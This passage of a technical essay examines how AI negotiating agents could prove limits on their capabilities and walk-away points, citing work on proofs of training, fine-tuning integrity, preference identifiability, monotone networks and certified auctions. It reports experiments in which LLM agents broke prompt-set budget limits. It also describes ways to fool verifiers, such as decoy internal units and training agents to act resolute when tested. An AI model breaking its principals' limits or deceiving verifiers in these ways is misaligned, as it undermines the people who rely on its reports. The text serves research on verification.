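Given aaaaa, the agent writes XYXYX and stops. There are three X's and two Y's, so the length is odd. Every decision compares two counts, which the transformers described by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues can do in one pass. A tool that counts letters would be even faster.

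The limit is also weaker for a real network, because its context is finite. A polynomial with 1,000 zeros can switch sign often enough to give the right answer for every length up to 1,000, so a large enough network could do the task in one pass. Limits of this kind would matter to B only in a contest so fast that A's agent had no time to write anything or call a tool.

### Problems that are hard for every agent

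Some limits apply to agents of any design. Suppose B protects a vault with a random 256-bit key, and the lock reveals only whether a guess is right. An agent that knows nothing about the key and makes a million guesses has about a one in 10^71 chance of opening the vault.

Most real ciphers give an attacker more information. A public key, for example, is enough to work out the matching secret key, and B relies on the calculation taking too long. Proving that A can't do this calculation would require proving that no fast method exists.

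Mathematicians have a few proofs of this kind, such as those for the EXPSPACE-complete questions about transformers. A recent one concerns multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, researchers had long conjectured that this takes barely more time than writing the tables down. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the number of operations grows as about n^2.25. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by nearly five for large tables, and no agent can find a method whose work grows more slowly. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it gives only the growth rate, not the minimum number of operations for tables of a particular size.

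The proof that VP ≠ VNP is even further from practical use. It concerns the permanent of an n-by-n table, which is found by choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. According to Aaronson, Anthropic proved that a circuit of additions and multiplications needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations to compute the permanent, for some constant c. That grows faster than any polynomial. But if c were 1, the minimum for n = 1,000 would be about 500,000 operations, fewer than the million entries in the table. The best known method takes around 2^1,000 operations, a number with 302 digits. An agent could use far fewer operations than that without contradicting the theorem.

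For most problems that matter in a conflict, B has to rely on an assumption, such as P ≠ NP. As Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, mathematicians have proved that three families of techniques cannot settle whether P = NP. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that a particular cipher is safe. It would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, and a cipher is safe only if nearly all its keys are hard to find.

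Experts' beliefs about hardness can also be wrong. In late November, Aaronson considered the Exponential Time Hypothesis to have been refuted by both OpenAI and Anthropic. The refutation had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%.

Assumptions behind cryptography already in use have failed too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

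The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so anyone who had argued a year earlier that no agent could exploit them, because experts thought the mathematics was sound, would have been wrong. The companies told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret, so for a time a few people knew of weaknesses that most users of the ciphers did not. In a bargain, A could know of a weakness in B's cipher that B does not, and could still truthfully report that experts consider the cipher unbreakable.

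A's cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs rest on similar assumptions. If those assumptions fail, A might be able to prove a false limit on its own capabilities.

### Proofs about training

A could also prove how it made its network. In a proof of training, A publishes a cryptographic commitment to the data, the starting weights and the training program, then proves that running the program on that data and those starting weights produces the final weights. If B fears an attack on its computers, A could add a proof that the data passed a filter that screens out hacking manuals.

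Proving every step is far too slow for a large model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), mention a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of light fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights. A large training run has millions of steps. They propose checking random steps instead:

1. Before training, A publishes hashes of the architecture, the data and the starting weights.
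2. During training, A publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device under the auditor's control records hashes of the traffic between A's machines.
3. The auditor picks a step. A reruns it and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes.

They estimate that this would add between 2% and 10% to the cost of training, and that a working demonstration is about 36 months away. The design still has 13 open problems. It covers only the first and largest stage of training, not the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

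Random checks are good at catching frequent cheating. If A falsified 1% of the steps, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. If A falsified one step in a million, the chance would be 0.03%. A might need only one false step to swap in different weights, so the auditor would need other checks against that.

An honest training run can also mislead B. Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, so A could try many random seeds and keep the network it likes best. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, trained 1,000 simple models on the same data with different seeds. By choosing among them, a dishonest owner could reverse up to 13.4% of a reference model's confident predictions, and all 1,000 models would pass a proof of training.

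Their solution is to prove how close the model is to the best possible one for its data. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors. For some simple models, the loss has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point w*. If the bowl curves upwards at least as fast as a known constant λ, then a model w satisfies

distance from w to w* ≤ (slope of the loss at w) / λ.

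With a slope of 0.001 and λ = 0.25, the model's weights are within 0.004 of the best model's. If changing the weights changes an answer by at most K times as much, A's answers differ from the best model's by at most 0.004K. Here a fact about training proves something about behaviour. Tan, Gascón and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simple classifier. The loss of a large language model does not have this bowl shape, so the argument does not apply to it.

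In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) link a language model's answers to an approved data set without proving every training step. They describe this as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to those data. B would be more interested in which data A left out.

Even a perfect proof that A left all hacking manuals out of the training data would not show that its agent can't hack. The agent might work out an attack from general knowledge of programming, or find a manual with a search tool. Models usually do worse on subjects missing from their training data, but there are exceptions, and there is no proven limit on how large they can be. Proof of how much computation went into training would also not establish what the agent can do. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10^25 training operations to identify general-purpose models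 that may pose systemic risk. A could one day prove that it stayed below this threshold, but B would still have to judge how capable such a model can be.

### Proofs that a network is close to a known one

If A built its network by fine-tuning a model that B already knows, A could prove that the two differ only a little. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, give zero-knowledge proofs for three kinds of limit:

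- A changed no more than a certain number of weights.
- The total size of the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) is below a certain value.
- The changes have low rank, which means that a few columns and rows of numbers generate all of them.

An update to a 4,096-by-4,096 table can change 16.8 million weights. If the update has rank 1, it is one column multiplied by one row, so 8,192 numbers describe it. To check that the update has rank 1, the verifier treats the tables as polynomials and compares them at one random point. The probability that a false claim passes is below 2^−243.

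The check on total size is less reliable than Shang and colleagues state. The verifier adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this several times, and accepts if every total is small enough. For a limit of 1 and 99% confidence, their formulas give 19 totals and a cutoff of about 4.06. According to their theorem, the true size is then at most about 1.34. But if A changes one weight by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, every total is either 4 or −4, so A passes with a change about three times as large as the theorem allows.

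A valid proof that an update is small limits how much new information A could have added. If each of the 8,192 numbers in the rank-1 update has 16 bits, the update can store at most 16 kilobytes. B could use this limit to show that A did not add a large secret database to a public model.

The size of a training update doesn't limit new abilities in the same way. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, and used a fixed formula to turn them into low-rank changes throughout a model with 7.6 billion weights. They report that its score on a set of maths word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Another table puts the original model at 88.2% on those problems, so the true gain may be much smaller. Across six maths tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training could change every weight.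 The scores for the original and fully trained models come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may explain part of the gain.

Those 26 bytes are 208 bits, so the chance that they can store a random 256-bit key is only one in 2^48. Yet they seem to have given the model about two thirds of the benefit of full training, probably because the model already had most of the ability and the update only brought it out. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) similarly found in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* that a rank-1 update gave a model with 32 billion weights 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning.

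A small change can also reverse an agent's decisions. In the two-unit network, changing the 12 to a 9 raises the score from −2 to 1 for offers of 50 to 60, so the network accepts these offers instead of rejecting them. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not guarantee benign behaviour.

### Which limits would help B

In the running example, B wants to know that A's chance of winning is at most 0.6. None of these limits proves that, but a proof of a small update comes closest, provided that A started from a public model. B can then study the public model with its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and needs to consider only updates of the proved kind. It can't try them all, since an update of even 13 16-bit numbers has about 4 × 10^62 possible settings. Still, B would learn more about A's agent this way than by testing an unrelated model, and the proof may take little enough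 computation to be worth requesting.

B can also create a limit without any proof from A. If B replaces its keys with new random ones after A has published a cryptographic commitment to its weights, those weights cannot contain the new keys. If the lock allows only ten guesses, no improvement in A's prompts or training makes guessing worthwhile. This does not limit A's strength in general, because A could still look for a way around the lock. But it could reduce what A can expect to take by force.

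## Whether a trained network has a walk-away point

A's walk-away point of 45 comes from calculating what a fight is worth to A. But A's agent does the bargaining, and a trained network won't necessarily act as if it had done this calculation. A can prove where its agent's walk-away point lies only if the agent has one.

### A definition in terms of behaviour

If everything about A's agent is fixed, including its prompt and its random numbers, then the history h of the negotiation so far (every offer and every word) determines whether the agent would accept or reject each offer B could make next. The agent has a behavioural walk-away point w(h) if it rejects every offer below w(h) and accepts every offer above it.

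This definition does not depend on what the agent wants or believes, so the weights and prompt determine exactly whether it is met. If offers are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and B always words them the same way, 101 runs are enough to determine whether w(h) exists and, if so, its value.

A trained network may have no walk-away point. The two-unit network accepts an offer of 40 but rejects one of 55, so no single number separates its rejections from its acceptances. Training corrects a network only on the offers that come up in training, so a network trained on few offers around 55 could learn something similar. If the agent draws new random numbers for each decision, its chance of accepting may also rise gradually, say from 5% at an offer of 40 to 95% at 50, with no sharp cutoff.

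Even if a network has a walk-away point after every history, that point may change from one history to the next. Some of this change is sensible. With nine rounds left, an agent may refuse 50 because it expects a better offer, and in the last round it may accept 46. Only the walk-away point in the last round is what economists call a reservation price.

Other changes in the walk-away point are harder to justify. It might drop from 45 to 43 if B mentions that other sellers have settled for 40, and a new line in A's own prompt could move it further. A claim that A never accepts less than 45 has to hold in all of these cases.

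### Why stubbornness is harder to prove than strength

Suppose A's agent is selling a machine, and A wants to prove to B that the agent refuses every offer below 60. The claim covers every possible conversation, so one accepted offer of 59 would refute it. A needs only one run to prove that the agent accepts 60, but this proof would weaken A's position. If the machine is worth 100 to B, B might have offered 75 to be safe, but can now offer 60.

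For capability, by contrast, the claim that helps A is the easy one to prove. This comparison follows from the logical form of the claims, not from a published result.

| Claim about A's agent | What proves it | Usual effect on A's bargaining position |
|---|---|---|
| It can win a certain simulated fight. | One run | Stronger |
| It cannot win that fight. | An argument that covers every prompt, tool and setting | Weaker |
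| It accepts 60. | One run | Weaker |
| It refuses everything below 60. | An argument that covers every offer and conversation | Stronger |

One run gives a lower bound on capability but an upper bound on a seller's walk-away point. The seller wants the buyer to believe this point is high.

Sometimes A does want B to know that it would accept 60. If B can pay at most 70 and believes that A will refuse anything under 80, B may give up on the deal. But A hardly needs cryptography for this, because it can make a binding offer to sell for 60.

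A could invite B to test the refusal claim on a copy of the agent. This would be risky for A, because B could search for a message that makes the copy accept 50 and, without telling A, use the same message in the real negotiation.

### The same refusals for different reasons

Two sellers can refuse every price below 60 for different reasons. The first has a cost of 60, so it would lose money at any lower price and gives up nothing by refusing. The second has a cost of 40 but expects future buyers to hear about the sale, so it holds out to build a reputation for toughness. The second seller is showing resolve, because each time it refuses 55, it gives up a profit of 15 rather than concede.

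As long as conditions stay the same, B doesn't need to know which seller it faces. But if B offers to keep the price secret, the second seller might accept 45, while the first would still refuse. So a proof that an agent refused low offers under one set of conditions doesn't show how it would behave under another.

Clifton describes a similar ambiguity in conflicts. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Two such agents that want different settlements behave as though they had made incompatible strategic commitments, although neither chose to make one.

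### What behaviour leaves open about preferences

Without further assumptions, B cannot work out A's preferences by watching A's agent, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a decision-maker as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the decision-maker's rationality and all of its mistakes. An observer who sees behaviour π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

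For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. A seller that refuses every offer below 60 could therefore want anything. It might want exactly what it does, with a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for every other. It might want the opposite and always pick the worst action for its own goal, or it might want nothing and simply react.

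Armstrong and Mindermann found that all three of these odd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes the explanation out, and the result holds in any reasonable programming language. Each explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The explanation most people would give, that the seller wants money and makes certain typical mistakes, is probably longer because it has to describe the mistakes, though they argue for this step without proving it. Reversing both the goal and the planner in that explanation gives another of about the same length.

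Their subject was human preferences, and the idea of a person who wants nothing and simply reacts seems absurd. But it is a fair literal description of a neural network, which is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. If B knew that, it could look up whether the agent accepts 55 and would not need A's preferences. B needs preferences to infer, from the situations it has seen, what the agent would do in others, and that inference always relies on some assumption about how the agent chooses.

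Suppose B assumes that A's agent always chooses what is best for it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what assumptions like this leave undetermined about an agent's rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the running example, A refuses any offer below 45 when its chance of winning is 0.6. The table gives three sets of values for winning and losing, including the costs of fighting, that would explain this.

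| Value of winning | Value of losing | Walk-away point at odds of 0.6 | Walk-away point at odds of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −15 | 45 | 65 |
| 65 | 15 | 45 | 55 |
| 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

At odds of 0.6, all three versions of A act identically. If A's odds improve to 0.8, their walk-away points differ by up to 20. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the rewards that fit the old behaviour can give that action any value in the new situation. This holds only when rewards depend on the outcome, as they do in a fight.

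Mistakes can tell B more than perfect choices. If A's agent always takes the better option, its refusal of 40 shows that it values a fight at more than 40, but not how much more. Suppose instead that it accepts an offer o with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(o − w))),

where w is the value it places on fighting and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. If it accepts 45 half of the time and 50 about 73% of the time, then w is 45 and β is 0.2. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons of this kind leave less open than perfect ones, because the error rate reveals the size of a preference as well as its direction. The method fails if the agent's mistakes follow some other pattern.

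Observing A at different odds also helps. In the table, the values of winning and losing are two unknowns, so the walk-away points at 0.6 and 0.8 together determine both. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an observer who can freely choose the agent's environment can recover its reward function as fully as theory allows in a few experiments. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to an added constant, if the agent balances reward against randomness in a known way.

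These results all assume something about the planner, which may be reasonable for a cooperative subject. But A chooses its agent's weights, so A could train the agent to act as if it valued fighting highly in any environment B is likely to test.

With access to the weights, B could study how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite goals lead to the same move. Alice holds a strong hand at poker, Bob bets with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win.

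Suppose Alice were a program in which one line estimated her chance of winning from the cards and another kept her in when that chance was above one half. This would suggest that she wants money. If the program instead estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and kept her in when it was below one half, this would suggest that she wants him to win. These conclusions would be justified only if the variable named "chance of winning" really held that chance, and the numbers inside a trained network have no names.

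### How language models bargain

Several experiments have tested whether language models stay within a limit that their prompt sets or implies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller with a production cost of 30 per unit bargained with a buyer who could resell each unit for 60, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Without a deal both got nothing, so each side's walk-away point was a profit of zero. Liang and Xu prompted both agents to reject any deal that would lose money.

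In the 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against itself, the weakest models made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for the strongest. Most of the bad deals came from the two models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). But Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models, took part in three loss-making deals in 480 negotiations as the seller against other companies' models.

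In 79% of the bad deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. To find its walk-away point here, a buyer must work out its expected sales under uncertain demand. An agent that follows its instructions but miscalculates expected sales will still accept deals it should refuse.

The prompt also set each agent's patience with a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay. The experiment's design explained only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total. The rest of the variation includes chance and differences between companies' models.

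Buyers got 71% of the gains on average when the prompt made them the more patient side, and 40% when it made the seller more patient. In theory, with perfectly rational agents, the buyer's share would have been about 91% and 13%. Liang and Xu point out that an owner can choose the patience in the prompt freely, regardless of how much the owner really loses by waiting. An agent that holds out for a better offer may therefore have an owner who urgently needs a deal.

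In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents haggled over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. The prompt gave each buyer a budget and each seller a wholesale cost, with instructions to reject any deal outside these limits. Depending on the model, buyers exceeded their budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, and sellers sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91%.

The agents broke their limits mostly when the buyer's budget was low. No buyer overspent when its budget was at least the retail price. Most sellers broke their limit more often when the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost, which made a sensible deal impossible. In those cases, one small model sold at a loss nearly 18.5% of the time. Buyers with a generous budget tended to accept the first price within it, although the prompt told them to get the lowest price they could.

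These models are now old. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them newer, in 1,800 negotiations each against a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. It counted a critical violation whenever an agent broke its walk-away price, went outside the permitted price range or made an invalid move. Seven models had no critical violations, and the highest rate was 2.06%.

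GPT-4o-mini was one of the seven, and it also had the lowest overspending rate in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but it was the worst model in Liang and Xu's. Comparing a price with a fixed limit is much easier than estimating profit under uncertain demand, which probably explains most of the difference. The model also closed few deals in the two experiments where it did well, so it had fewer chances to accept a bad one.

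Even a perfect record in 1,800 negotiations does not rule out violations. If those negotiations were random draws from one pool, B could be 99% confident only that the violation rate is below about 0.26%, which would allow about 2,600 violations in a million negotiations. An opponent who searches for weaknesses could find violations much more often than random sampling would.

Wording did affect how much the agents conceded. In some negotiations, the simulated opponent's messages hinted at its attitude, while its offers followed the same rules as before. Every model's share of the gains was between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points smaller with these hints. Zhang and colleagues also found that each model had a stable bargaining style, but that a tough style did not imply a firm limit. GLM-5.1 held out for good prices when a deal was possible but broke its limit when no deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro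 conceded quickly but kept to its limit.

### Whether language models have stable utilities

In these experiments, the limit came from the prompt. A model might also have preferences of its own, acquired in training, and if its weights encoded them as numbers, A could try to prove what those numbers are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that such preferences exist. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the formula

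P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two average utilities differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Probes reading the models' intermediate numbers could also predict the utilities, and for large models they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers used similar questions to find how much future money a model treats as equal to $1,000 now. In principle, the same approach could find the share of a prize that a model treats as equal to a fight.

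When answering open-ended questions, the largest model chose the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. This is far above chance if there are many options, but a walk-away point that held 60% of the time would be of little use in a negotiation.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these utilities motivate behavior. They first reproduced the earlier finding in seven newer models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

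Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to try hard.

This experiment measured effort, not choices between deals. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Measured utilities may therefore help B predict which deals an agent would accept, but there is less reason to think they show how hard it would bargain.

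Other work supports both sides. When a model answers with a single token, it converts a raw score for each option into a probability, using a formula that economists have long applied to noisy choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats these scores as utilities and finds that they are highly consistent about economic matters. But any network that chooses a token this way has these scores, so their existence proves little. The study also distinguishes being consistent from being unaffected by irrelevant features. If swapping the labels of two options changed the gap between their scores, part of that gap would reflect the labels rather than the deals.

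*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives stronger evidence that models represent preferences internally. It identifies a direction in the internal numbers of Gemma-3-27B that predicts which of two tasks the model prefers. Pushing the numbers along this direction strongly affected which task the model completed, so the model uses what the direction represents. But when the prompt gave the model an evil persona, its preferences shifted, and the values measured along the direction shifted with them.

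According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), models' choices between gambles have become much more stable, perhaps because models increasingly calculate expected values. In some scenarios, most of the remaining instability came from adding "your goal is to maximize X" to the prompt. A negotiating agent's prompt will usually contain an instruction like this.

There is now good evidence that many models rank outcomes consistently while their instructions stay the same. The evidence that the weights alone determine a single ranking is much weaker, because a new persona or goal can change the ranking.

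### What a value inside the network would prove

Even if B could find the number that A's network assigns to a deal, B would not know how the network would use it. Suppose the network computes v = o − 45 for an offer o, and accepts if v + g is positive, where g depends on the wording of B's message. For ordinary messages g is 0, so the agent accepts offers above 45. But one flattering phrase raises g to 10, so the agent accepts offers above 35 when B's message includes it.

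A could prove that its network contains v and that v is −5 for an offer of 40. To prove that the agent refuses 40, A would also have to prove that g never exceeds 5 for any message B could send.

A could also use a number inside the network to mislead B. A might add a unit that computes o − 80 and connect its output to nothing. A zero-knowledge proof that the unit gives −20 for an offer of 60 would be valid, yet the agent would accept 46. Changing an internal number and observing the agent's choices can expose such a decoy. These experiments show that a number affects the choices on the inputs tested, but they don't rule out that something else does too.

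A value estimate v would help most if the network's decision depended on it alone. B could then ignore everything that happens after the network computes v, and A would only have to prove that v is negative for every offer below 45, whatever the history or other text that feeds into v. The owner could avoid needing this proof by leaving the final decision to a simple rule outside the network.

A number for the value of fighting has another weakness, because it is a forecast that depends on what the agent will do later. The network may value a fight at 45 assuming the agent will fight to the end, but the agent may then surrender after the first heavy loss. To prove its resolve, A would have to prove how the agent acts at each later stage of the fight.

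### Willingness to fight without a short description

A network may have no single number that serves as its walk-away point. Clifton suggests that willingness to fight might have no short description, a difficulty that is not specific to neural networks. Suppose that whether A keeps fighting depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether a certain ally has left or a certain city has fallen, and that there is no pattern to which combinations make A fight. A complete description would then need an entry for each of the 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion entries.

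B could simulate A's agent in 1,000 of these situations, chosen at random, to estimate how often it fights on. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. B still wouldn't know what the agent would do in any particular situation outside the sample. B could check any situation it could specify exactly by running one more simulation, but it has to decide what to offer before it knows how a fight would unfold, which would depend partly on B's own moves.

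Clifton suggests that agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report only what the bargain requires. This could protect A's secrets, but the copies would still have to run as many simulations.

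## Designing an agent whose walk-away point can be proved

A can build the agent so that a short, fixed program makes the final decision on every deal. It can then prove a refusal claim about that program, rather than about a network it trained without such a proof in mind.

### A fixed rule around the network

Suppose again that A is selling a machine and wants to prove that its agent refuses every price below 60. B sends each offer o as a number instead of text, and the program does the following:

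1. If o is not a whole number from 0 to 1,000, reject it.
2. If o is below 60, reject it.
3. Otherwise, run the network on o and the history of the negotiation, and return its answer.

The program can accept an offer only at step 3, and an offer below 60 never reaches that step. This proves the refusal claim for every history and any weights, because the proof doesn't depend on what the network computes. B can check it by reading three lines.

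The agent also makes its own offers, and the network might offer to sell for 50. So the program has to block outgoing offers below 60 too.

A walk-away point requires the agent to refuse every offer below 60 and to accept offers of 60 or more. The rule proves only the first, because the network may still refuse 80. A could prove the second as well by replacing the network in step 3 with the word "accept", but the agent would then take the first offer of 60 or more without trying for a better one.

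*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament with a check of this kind. In one negotiation, the check stopped a language model from accepting when no standing offer was within its own price range. Two turns later, the model tried three times to accept but included an amount each time, which the format does not allow. It ran out of attempts and forfeited. A strict rule that prevents bad deals can also end a negotiation over a formatting mistake.

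Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, take pricing away from the network altogether. Their agent hires lorries for a freight broker. If t is the fraction of the available rounds that has passed, it offers

lowest rate + t^(1/β) × (target rate − lowest rate),

where β controls how early it concedes. With a lowest rate of $1,800, a target of $2,100 and β = 1, it offers $1,950 halfway through. It accepts any rate no higher than its own current offer, so while the target stays the same it never pays more than $2,100. If a market update lowers the target below an offer already made, the agent repeats that offer. Nguyen and colleagues proved that its offers never go down. A language model, if there is one, only translates between numbers and messages.

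In negotiations over invented loads with scripted carriers, the formula reached a deal 64.4% of the time and a language model that set its own prices did so 69.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula got somewhat better prices. But against carriers that barely moved from their opening price, it reached a deal only 4.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the language model.

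### Keeping the threshold secret

If B can read the number 60 in the program, B will offer 60. A can instead publish the program with the number left blank and a cryptographic commitment to the missing number, T. When B offers 55, A rejects the offer and proves in zero knowledge that 55 is below T.

To prove that T is above 55, A has to show that T − 56 is not negative. The arithmetic in such proofs wraps around like a clock with an enormous number of hours, so a negative number looks like a huge positive one. A therefore proves that T − 56 fits into ten binary digits, so it lies between 0 and 1,023. If T is 60, the difference is 4, or 0000000100 in binary. A commits cryptographically to each digit, then proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up T − 56. B learns only that T is above 55. The proof involves ten digits instead of billions of weights, so it takes very little computation.

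In the same way, A could prove before the negotiation starts that T is at least 50, but each further proof reveals a little more about T. If A had to prove after every offer whether that offer was below T, B could find any threshold from 0 to 100 within seven offers by halving the remaining range each time. A can reveal less by rejecting some offers without showing whether the rule or the network caused the rejection.

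### Networks that never penalise a better offer

A could also build the network itself to be easier to check. The two-unit network accepted 40 but rejected 55 because one of its units computes max(0, 60 − o), which falls as the offer rises. A network is monotone in the price if raising the price never lowers its score.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe the simplest way to guarantee that a network's score never falls as the price rises. The network has no negative weights, and its activation functions, such as the ReLU, never fall as their input rises. Raising the price therefore cannot lower the output of any unit in any layer, so it cannot lower the score. Anyone with access to the weights can verify this for every price by checking that none of them are negative.

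If prices are whole numbers and the network's other inputs stay fixed, one run at 59 is enough to prove the refusal claim, because a network that rejects 59 must also reject every lower price. If the network accepts 60 in a second run, it must also accept every higher price, so the two runs determine the walk-away point exactly.

The same reasoning works for several numerical terms at once. If the network is monotone in each term and rejects one package, it must reject every package that is no better on any term. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this idea to prove that systems such as road networks never enter an unsafe state. Its method replaces a claim about a continuous range of states with a finite number of checks at region boundaries. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour certified a system with 13,659 variables, while the comparison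 methods failed to reach an answer or ran out of memory. They assume that the system is monotone, whereas A can prove from the weights that the network is.

Monotonicity helps less with text, because messages have no natural order from worse to better. A would need a separate check for every message B might write. A could avoid this by limiting how much the wording can change the score. In the earlier example, a flattering phrase added 10 to the network's score of o − 45. If a fixed line of the program limits the effect of wording to 5, the agent refuses every offer of 40 or less, whatever B writes.

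A network with ordinary ReLUs and no negative weights is monotone, but it can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. If such a network refuses two packages, it must also refuse the package halfway between them, even if A would prefer that balanced package to both. Sartor and colleagues proved that alternating ReLUs with their mirror image, min(0, z), removes this restriction. Three hidden layers are then enough to match any monotone function at any finite number of points.

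Alternating the units does not help when a higher offer is a reason to refuse. If a stranger offers 900 for a painting that A thought was worth 50, A might be wise to have the painting valued before accepting. But a monotone agent that would accept 60 must also accept 900.

A could instead train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotone. Liu et al. (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, do this by increasing a penalty during training until the proof succeeds.

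### Auction networks with proved incentives

Researchers have developed these methods further for auctions in which a network takes the bids as input and determines who wins and what they pay. The important claim is that bidders cannot gain by lying. Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to a bidder who bids honestly, wins and pays 0.5, gaining 0.3. If a bid of 0.6 would have won at a price of 0.4, the bidder could have gained 0.4. A bidder's regret is the most it could have increased its gain by lying, here at least 0.1. An auction is strategy-proof if every bidder's regret is zero whatever the items are worth to the bidders.

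An earlier system, RegretNet, trained networks to keep regret low, but only estimated it by searching for profitable lies. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, calculated the best possible lie exactly, using integer programming. This method finds the highest value of a quantity under linear conditions when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU, with input z between a negative number l and a positive number u, gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. Its output x must satisfy

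x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These conditions force x to be 0 when δ is 0 and to equal z when δ is 1. A solver then looks for the most profitable bid. It can discard a whole group of switch combinations once it has shown that none of them yields a better bid than the best found so far.

| Auction | Average time per certificate | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.03 to 26 seconds | 0.004 to 0.019 |
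| 2 bidders, 2 items | 2.5 to 17 seconds | 0.011 to 0.017 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 5 seconds | 0.021 |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | 161 seconds | 0.034 |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 72 seconds | 0.024 |

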